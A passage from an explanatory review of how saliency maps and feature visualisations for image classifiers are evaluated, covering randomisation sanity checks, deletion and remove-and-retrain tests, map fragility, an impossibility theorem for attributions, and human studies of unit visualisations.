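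The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, which would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know about the labels. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps mostly changed sign but kept the shape of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues thought that an analyst could mistake these for the maps of a properly trained network. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, includes this test and notes that researchers have reported it only for attributions, although it could also be used for other kinds of explanation.

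### Edges and copies of the image

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no network or training data, so it can't explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found a striking resemblance, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. They warn of confirmation bias, because an object's edges usually include the parts a person expects the network to use. The viewer therefore finds the expected evidence even in a picture that doesn't depend on the network.

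They also showed how an untrained network's saliency map can mark edges. For example, a row of dark pixels with a value of 1 might be followed by bright pixels with a value of 5. A single filter with the arbitrary weights 2, −3 and 2 slides along the row, each result passes through a ReLU, and the logit is the sum of the ReLU outputs. Every unit is active except the one centred on the first bright pixel, whose input is 2×1 − 3×5 + 2×5 = −3. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights that connect it to active units. In the flat parts of the row this is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, but around the edge the gradients are −1, 4 and −1. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Different weights would give different values, so the plain gradient can pass the test and still show edges.

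Guided Backpropagation has a stronger tendency to reproduce the image, because it discards negative signals on the way back. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-Based Visualizations*. The main idea is visible in a network with one large hidden layer. Unit k has random weights wₖ and contributes vₖ times its activation to the logit, so the gradient is the sum of vₖwₖ over the active units. A unit is active only if wₖ · x is positive, which means that its weights resemble the image x to some extent. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average over the active units is

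E[w | w · x > 0] = σ√(2/π) × x/|x|

This is a scaled copy of the image. In the ordinary gradient, vₖ is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the units with a positive vₖ, so the copies add up and the map looks like the image. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch, and the map recovers the image only partly.

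*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) studied a related problem in relevance rules that pass only positive contributions backwards. Suppose each layer has two units, and each step backwards gives a unit two thirds of the relevance of the unit directly above it and one third of the relevance of the other unit above. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the shares are 67% and 33% after one step, 56% and 44% after two, and 52% and 48% after three. If it starts at the second unit, the shares are reversed, so after three steps the two cases are almost the same. A map computed this way hardly depends on which class it is supposed to explain.

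### Objections to the test

A map for a trained network might resemble a map for a random one because both correctly show what their networks respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing except a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use in the test.

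They therefore designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some of the images, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks were correct for 99% of new images. For the third task, they put two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a particular group of five classes. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient passed on all three tasks. In the espresso example, Guided Backpropagation's map for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both photographs.

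The evidence is mainly example maps that readers compare by eye, and the network in the third task was correct for only about 77% of new pairs. The evidence still refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights, because a method that ignored them would give the same map for every network with the same design. Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, had already found clear differences between Guided Backpropagation maps for random and trained networks. They also judged the maps by eye, but they used ResNets rather than Inception v3 and kept the colour information in the gradients. Their result is compatible with the theory. As they summarise it, the method recovers the image when the weights are random and highlights more relevant pixels after training.

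If the knee network relies on the initials, Guided Backpropagation may well highlight them, because the initials and the joint are separate objects, like the espresso and the baboon. A clean outline of the joint would be much weaker evidence that the network relies on the joint, because a random network can produce one too. Itazuri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing such maps with a suitable reference, and a map for a random network is an obvious choice.

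Binder and colleagues raise two other objections. The first is that the test rewards noise. SSIM depends on the covariance between two patches, which is close to zero if either patch is noise, so a method that returned fresh random noise each time would score very well even though it explains nothing. Plain gradients are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps, and the test can't separate this advantage from real dependence on the weights.

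Their second objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential after the layers above them are randomised. Suppose that two equally large groups of units feed into a unit through random weights, and that every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful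 map should have stayed similar too.

These points explain why a good map might change only a little when the top layers are random. They are a weaker defence of the Guided Backpropagation maps in the 2018 study, which stayed the same after every layer had been randomised. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurs the highest-ranked regions and measures the drop in the output. That could happen if a trained network often relies on the edges that Guided Backpropagation redraws. Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights, but conclude that the randomisation test can only be passed or failed, and that researchers shouldn't use it to rank the methods that pass.

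### Revised tests from 2024 to 2026

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) changes the test to meet these objections. The first version of the new test randomises the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, which removes much of the advantage of noisy methods. As expected, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. Noise had exaggerated the differences between methods, but most of the gap remained: the largest difference in SSIM fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

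Their second version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel at all. It measures the entropy of each map, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values, and calculates how much it rises when all the weights are random:

score = (entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The score avoids SSIM's bias but relies on the assumption that a random network should have a more complex map than a trained one.

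Whether a method passes the test can still depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the maps that a method called SplitLRP produced before and after. The maps were the same by rank correlation (about 1.00) but clearly different by SSIM (about 0.45 to 0.56). *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image transformer that produces its own map along with its prediction. The old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests failure, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

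Cosine similarity is misleading here because smooth maps without negative values get high scores on it. For example, if one map scores three patches 10, 9 and 8 and another scores them 8, 9 and 10, their cosine similarity is about 0.98, although the ranking is reversed. Comparing the rankings shows whether the maps agree on which patches matter most.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains the predictions of weather and climate models, handles calibration differently. It compares the trained model's maps with those of five models with random weights, then compares the random models' maps with each other. The second comparison shows how much similarity comes from the input and the model's design alone. In a case study of Hurricane Laura, the trained model's maps were always less similar to the random models' maps than the random models' maps were to each other, which is good evidence that training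 had changed the maps.

Test results can also depend on the network's design, so a method that passes on one network may fail on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed form of Guided Backpropagation to several networks that draw boxes around objects, and singled out Faster R-CNN as one on which the method failed. Anyone who relies on a map should therefore run the test on the network in question. Sarpong and Commey also stress that passing both randomisation tests is necessary but not sufficient.

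### A shift that the network cancels

The second requirement was that a map should stay the same when the network's behaviour does. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested this by adding a constant to the input and adjusting the network to cancel it exactly. If c is the shift, W the weights of the first layer and b its constants, replacing b with b − Wc gives

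W(x + c) + (b − Wc) = Wx + b

Everything after this point in the network is unchanged, so the altered network gives the same answer for every shifted image as the original network gives for the unshifted one. The gradients, Guided Backpropagation maps and Grad-CAM maps are also the same. But gradient times input changes, because it multiplies the same gradients by different pixel values.

The toy network from the previous section shows how large the effect can be. Its logit for grade 4 was 2 × letter + 3 × gap. The X-ray had a letter pixel of 1 and a gap pixel of 0, so their gradient times input attributions were 2 and 0. Suppose we add 1 to both pixels and subtract 5 from the logit to compensate. The pixels are now 2 and 1, and the logit is still 4 + 3 − 5 = 2, but the attributions are 4 and 3. The gap between the bones, which had appeared irrelevant, now appears almost as important as the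 initials, although the network's behaviour has not changed.

Integrated Gradients gives the same 4 and 3 if the baseline stays at zero, but goes back to 2 and 0 if the baseline moves with the image. The shift can also differ between pixels. If c were a faint drawing, parts of it would appear in the map wherever the gradient was not zero.

Developers routinely subtract the average brightness of the training images before an image enters the network. One developer may do this in a separate program and another may build it into the first layer. Their networks would give the same output for every X-ray, but gradient times input would produce different maps. Neither map is necessarily wrong, because the two in effect use different baselines. Zero stands for average grey in the first network's input and black in the second's.

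### Invisible changes to the image

A map can also change while the network stays the same. *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) and *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski and colleagues, 2019) show that changes to an image too faint to see can alter its map without altering the prediction. Adversarial examples, by contrast, change the prediction. Someone could use such a change to move the map's bright region on a knee X-ray from the initials to the joint while the network still predicted grade 4.

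The reason is curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. If g is the gradient, H the table of second derivatives, and δ a small change to the image, then

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, and the new gradient ≈ g + Hδ

Changing the map without changing the prediction requires a δ that makes Hδ large but has little effect on F. Small changes at right angles to g have almost no effect on the logit, and an image with 50,176 pixels has 50,175 independent such directions to search.

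A function of two pixels makes this concrete:

F = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the output is 1 and the gradient is 1 for both pixels. If x₂ increases by about 0.031 (π/100), the output stays at 1 but the gradient for x₂ becomes −1. Both maps give the correct slopes, but x₂ can never change the output by more than 0.02, so its slope was a poor measure of its importance even before the increase.

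Smoothing helps for the same reason. If SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the score of x₁ stays at 1, while the score of x₂ shrinks to about 0.011 before the change and −0.011 after it. The two maps are then nearly identical, and both sensibly rank x₁ above x₂.

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed smoothing the network instead of the image. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, so a tiny change to the image can switch many units on or off and rearrange the gradient. For the purpose of computing the map, they replace each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

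softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

The curvature of this function is at most β/4. If β is 10 and a unit's input rises from −0.01 to 0.01, the slope increases only from 0.475 to 0.525.

With either kind of smoothing, the map describes an averaged or rounded function instead of the network itself. Heavy smoothing could also remove real evidence if the network depends on fine detail. None of these remedies protects much against a dishonest developer, who can train a network to produce misleading maps while keeping its predictions almost unchanged.

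## Do the highlighted pixels drive the prediction?

A saliency map can change when the model's weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers have therefore tried to test whether a map's highest-ranked pixels drive the prediction. But "drive" has several senses, and a map may be right in one and wrong in another.

### One function, three answers

Suppose again that the hospital prints its initials in two corners of the knee X-ray, and that the score for grade 4 is simply the brightness of the brighter copy:

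f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

The first copy has a brightness of 1 and the second, slightly faded, has 0.9. The baseline is (0, 0), with both corners black. On the straight line from the baseline to the image, x₁ is larger than x₂ at every point after the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives the two copies (1, 0). Shapley values average each copy's contribution over the two orders in which the copies can be added. If the first copy is added first, it contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. In the other order, the second contributes 0.9 and the first contributes 0.1. The averages are (0.55, 0.45). Blacking out only the first copy lowers the output by 0.1, and blacking out only the second leaves it unchanged, which gives (0.1, 0).

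Each result is correct, but for a different question. Integrated Gradients shows which copy the output follows as the whole image brightens from black. Shapley values show how much each copy adds on average when the two appear in random order, and the deletions show what happens when only one copy is removed. A doctor who wants to know what would happen if the hospital stopped printing its initials needs a fourth calculation, which removes both copies. The output then falls from 1 to 0. If she used (0.1, 0) instead, she would wrongly conclude that the initials hardly matter.

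### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues, who also devised RISE, introduced the most common scores for a whole map. For deletion, a program replaces the pixels with those of a blank or blurred image, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the probability p of the class after each step. The score is the average:

deletion = (1/N) Σₖ p(image without its top k pixels)

A low score means the probability fell quickly. The PhaseWin comparison uses the insertion score, which adds the pixels back, so a high score is better.

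In the example with two copies, blacking out the first and then the second gives outputs of 0.9 and 0, for a deletion score of 0.45. The reverse order gives 1 and 0, for a score of 0.5. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both rank the first copy higher, so both score 0.45, although they give the second copy completely different attributions. As Schinagl and colleagues point out, the two scores depend only on the order of the pixels, not on the size of the attributions.

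A more serious flaw, common to all erasure tests, is that the holes themselves may change the output. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, an image classifier that was correct for 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

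### Removing the pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed testing the maps themselves by retraining, a method they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch. They ran the test on ImageNet and two smaller sets of photographs, Birdsnap (birds) and Food 101, and trained five networks for each combination of method and fraction of pixels removed. They used random rankings as a control, because removing the pixels that a useful method ranks highest should at least lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random.

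The table gives the new networks' accuracy, in percent, when only a tenth of the pixels remained. With a good ranking, accuracy should be low if the lowest-ranked tenth remains and high if the highest-ranked tenth remains. With whole images, networks reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet and 66.65% on Birdsnap.

| Ranking | ImageNet, lowest 10% kept | Birdsnap, lowest 10% kept | Birdsnap, highest 10% kept |
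|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

The first three methods did worse than chance at finding pixels whose removal lowers accuracy. SmoothGrad did no better. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the tenth of pixels it ranked lowest still reached 65.02% accuracy. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Like SmoothGrad, both compute gradients for noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

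The last two columns suggest part of the reason. For the plain gradient, the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels was almost as informative as the highest-ranked tenth. Hooker and colleagues ranked the scores with their signs, so the bottom of the list contained the pixels with the most strongly negative gradients, which may affect the prediction just as much. Squaring moves these pixels to the top. Squaring the gradients without averaging over noisy copies made the simple methods slightly better than chance. That improvement is much too small to explain the results of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues leave unexplained.

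The retraining test also measures something other than which features the model uses. Hooker and colleagues checked it on artificial data with 16 features, all of which contained the same random noise in different proportions. Only four also contained the signal that determined the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. Without retraining, as in the older test, it fell quickly, which they count as an error in that test.

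But those 12 features are useful to a linear model. They contain the noise without the signal, so the model can use them to subtract the noise from the other four. Removing them damages a calculation that the original model performs. A new model can instead cancel the noise by comparing the remaining four features with one another.

The same problem arises with the knee network. A faithful map would rank the initials first. But if a researcher erased the initials from every training image, a new network would learn to grade the joint instead and might do nearly as well, so the faithful map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that duplicated evidence has a similar effect, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is removed.

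### Holes that reveal the class

Retraining also allows the new network to learn from where pixels were erased. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test erases it. A new network can then use the position of the hole to answer, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the test gives the map the worst possible score even though the map is right.

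Rong and colleagues describe the problem using mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If C is the class, M the set of removed pixels and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the values of the remaining pixels, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape and position of the holes, and the third is what the holes would add if the altered image were already known. In the example, the remaining pixels are plain background and contribute 0 bits, while the position of the hole contributes 1 bit. If the hole is visible, the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit, enough for a perfect answer. If the replacement hides the hole completely, the third term is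 1 and the total is 0, which correctly matches the information in the remaining pixels.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the altered image looks more like an ordinary one. Earlier tests often ranked methods differently depending on whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, and Rong and colleagues report that ROAD made the two rankings much more consistent. They also found that skipping the retraining, and so testing the original network, did not significantly change the results and saved up to 99% of the computation.

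ROAD is still biased towards smooth maps. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the pixels around scattered holes preserve most of the missing information, while one large hole can remove a whole object. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied remove-and-retrain to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. It slightly outperformed the paper's own method, which performed about as well as Grad-CAM after smoothing. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that smoothing a map usually improved its ROAD score too, even though smoothing uses only the map and so can't add information about the network.

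### Networks whose relevant pixels are known

Researchers can avoid removing pixels by building a dataset in which they know where the evidence is. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) introduced BlockMNIST, whose images each contain a top and a bottom block. The digit that determines the label appears in only one block, which varies between images. The gradient maps of ordinary networks often highlighted both blocks. The paper calls this feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence lies in other images. It also proves that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

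A gradient map can highlight a region that contains no evidence. Suppose the logit is F = top + bottom, and an image has evidence only in the top block, so its values are (1, 0). The gradient is (1, 1), because adding evidence to the bottom block would also raise the score. The map correctly shows sensitivity, but a person who reads it as showing where the evidence is will be wrong about the bottom block. Gradient times input gives (1, 0). For the same reason, if the hospital's initials appear in the left corner of some knee X-rays and in the right corner of others, a gradient map could highlight an empty corner.

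In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) modified existing datasets so that they knew which features a network had to use to predict well. For example, if a researcher gives photographs random labels and then adds a mark to those with one of the labels, a network can beat chance on new photographs only by using the mark. Zhou and colleagues found deficiencies in saliency maps, attention weights, and rationales, which are passages that a text model selects as the basis for its answer.

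A researcher may know that one network relies on a feature more than another network does, even without knowing the feature's exact importance. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained pairs of such networks and compared their maps. Some methods were more likely than others to give high scores to features that mattered little.

### The impossibility theorem

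These experiments do not rule out a better method that would pass every test, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method exists within one large family of methods, for one common kind of question. The question is how the output would respond if a particular pixel changed by up to δ. A doctor asks this kind of question to find out whether the network is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray, and a loan applicant asks it to find out whether a higher income would help.

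The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the network's output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, each pixel must receive the same attribution as if its function stood alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, and that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

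Now suppose that the doctor uses only the attribution to decide whether the output stays flat or changes. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly answers "flat", and her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly answers "changes", each taken for the network on which she does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so no rule for reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

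The proof builds networks that behave differently near the image but have the same attribution. Suppose the image is a single pixel with a value of 1, the baseline is 0, and the pixel can change by up to 0.1. One function is f(x) = x. Another rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.9, then stays flat. A third rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls, passing through 1 at x = 1. In every case f(1) − f(0) = 1, so the attribution must be 1 by completeness. We therefore can't tell from the attribution whether brightening the pixel would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. With more pixels, each of these functions can be one term in a sum, and by linearity the pixel's attribution is still 1.

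The flat function is a case of saturation, the problem that Integrated Gradients was designed to solve. An attribution of 1 correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but it gives no information about the effect of small changes to the image. By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient always detects whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, though it may fail for larger ones.

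Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. This is inaccurate, since Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both required properties. The theorem limits what people can infer from a method's scores.

The theorem concerns the worst case, which training may never produce. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues examine a simple family of functions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. For instance, if n = 2 and the baseline values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

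They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range to find the networks' true responses. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image experiments are a harsh test because they evaluate individual pixels, while people usually read a map by regions. But the theorem also extends to groups of features.

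*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues for scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. The two copies of the initials show why this can help. Separate scores for the copies can't show that either one is nearly enough on its own, but a score of 1 for the pair describes what happens when both disappear.

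### Asking the network directly

The theorem does not apply when someone asks a narrow question and runs the network to answer it. A doctor needs to run the network only twice to find out whether covering the initials would lower the score for grade 4. Questions about a range of changes take more runs. They also require some limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise the output could spike between any two tested inputs.

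Suppose that the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of brightness, and the doctor wants to know whether brightening a pixel by up to 0.05 could ever move the output by 0.01. If it could, the output must differ from its original value over a brightness range of at least 0.01, a fifth of the range she is testing. Each random trial therefore has at least a one in five chance of finding the change, and 11 trials have at least a 91% chance. For ten pixels that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 trials are enough for a sensitivity above 90% with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach can't cover a whole X-ray. A map can still help the doctor choose which region to test.

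### The settings of the test

Testing whether a saliency map is faithful involves the same kinds of choices as making one. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to five of these choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, how the input is perturbed, and the quantity passed back through the layers. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. They also note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

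The toy network from the earlier sections, whose logit is 2 × letter + 3 × gap, shows how a test can favour a method. The letter pixel is white (1) and the gap pixel is black (0). If the test erases pixels by painting them black, erasing the letter lowers the logit by 2 and erasing the gap changes nothing. If it paints them white, erasing the letter changes nothing and erasing the gap raises the logit by 3. A map will therefore look more faithful when its baseline is the colour the test paints.

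Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of such choices on breast MRI scans. Their transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It was correct for only 57% of the 116 test scans, but an explanation can be faithful to a weak classifier. They deleted patches in the order given by each map, using four methods. Two methods replaced patches with fixed values far darker or brighter than anything in the test scans, and a third used the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations, so it doesn't need a replacement colour. The table gives some of the deletion scores, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout adds gradients to attention rollout.

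| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than a random ranking, probably because a few very dark patches disrupt the network wherever they are. With attention masking, the same Grad-CAM maps beat the random ranking by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor results with black patches to fixed replacement values in general, but Grad-CAM was also well ahead of the random ranking with white patches, so their figures show the problem only for black.

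The paper also concludes that the ranking of the best methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is weaker, because Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout never differed by more than 0.010 and their 95% confidence intervals always overlapped. Small gaps also deserve caution because the paper gives two deletion scores, 0.412 and 0.445, for what appears to be the same test of a method called GMAR.

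Whether a map explained one class or all of them made a larger difference. Attention rollout gives the same map for every class, while Grad-CAM gives a separate map for each, and the deletion score measures the probability of a single class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, its score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. Much of Grad-CAM's lead over attention rollout may therefore come from having a separate map for each class.

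## What do a network's internal units and features respond to?

If a faithful saliency map of the knee X-ray is bright over the hospital's initials, the network may have recognised letters or just responded to a bright patch in a corner that is usually black. To tell these apart, researchers examine units inside the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit as any part of the network that produces a single number for each input and could have a meaning of its own. A unit can be one neuron, one feature map of a convolutional layer, or one direction in a layer's activations.

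### Images that excite a unit

The simplest way to study a unit is to run many photographs through the network and look at those that activate it most. The trouble is that things occur together in photographs. If a unit's top images all show dogs' faces, it might respond to the eyes, the fur or the whole face. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains how to synthesise an image instead. The procedure starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation a with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels a small step η in the direction that raises the activation:

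x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

After many steps of this gradient ascent, the image excites the unit strongly. Unfortunately it also consists mostly of noise and fine repeating patterns that never occur in photographs, and that seem closely related to adversarial examples. Researchers therefore restrict the image, which they call regularisation. One method subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels:

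maximise a(x) − λ Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over neighbouring pixels i and j

A larger λ removes more noise but also discourages real edges. Another method randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A further method keeps the image close to what a second model has learned about real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures but makes it hard to know which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model.

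A single synthetic image can mislead about what a unit responds to. For one unit in the image classifier GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), the image showed two eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Generating several images together, with a penalty for similarity, produced some without eyes and one with upward curves. This suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur. The photographs that activated it broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

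### Can people predict a unit's response?

If these images explain a unit, people who have seen them should be able to predict its response to new images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people synthetic images or photographs that strongly or weakly activated a feature map in GoogLeNet, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Photographs may have helped more partly because the test images were also photographs, but the network has to classify photographs too.

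Synthetic images are supposed to isolate what causes a unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different square patch covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. Without explanatory images, people were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could often guess which part of a photograph mattered. Synthetic images raised this to 67% or 68%, and explanatory photographs did about as well.

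Both experiments used test photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as explanations and extreme test images, people scored about 80% on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. They then repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores fell sharply with photographs as explanations and almost to chance with synthetic images. This matters for explaining predictions because the image being classified will rarely be among the few that activate a unit most.

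Knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its other values. For example, x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ both rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so two units with these responses would share the same most exciting input and the same least exciting input. But at x = 0.5, the first response is about 0.001 and the second about 0.999. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing its most and least exciting inputs isn't enough to guarantee a correct answer about even whether its response to a new input is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

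### A visualisation of something else

Geirhos and colleagues also built a unit whose visualisation has nothing to do with its normal behaviour. They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They then trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and connected the three. With 100 standing for any large number, the connections amount to

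B = max(0, D − 100E), C = max(0, F − 100(1 − E)), A = B + C

Suppose D is 7 and F is 5. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 5 and A copies the feather unit. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so B is 7, C is 0 and A copies the doughnut unit. Gradient ascent starts from noise, which E classifies as synthetic, so it produces an image of a doughnut even though A responds only to feathers when the input is a photograph. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1, its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could use the same method to deceive an auditor who relied on visualisations.

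Most developers have no reason to do this, so the experiment on an ordinary Inception V1 is more important. Geirhos and colleagues generated an image for each class and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs. They scaled the comparison so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and two of different classes scored 0. The synthetic images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, which means their activations were about as similar to those of photographs of their own class as a photograph of a different class would be. The similarity increased only in the last third.

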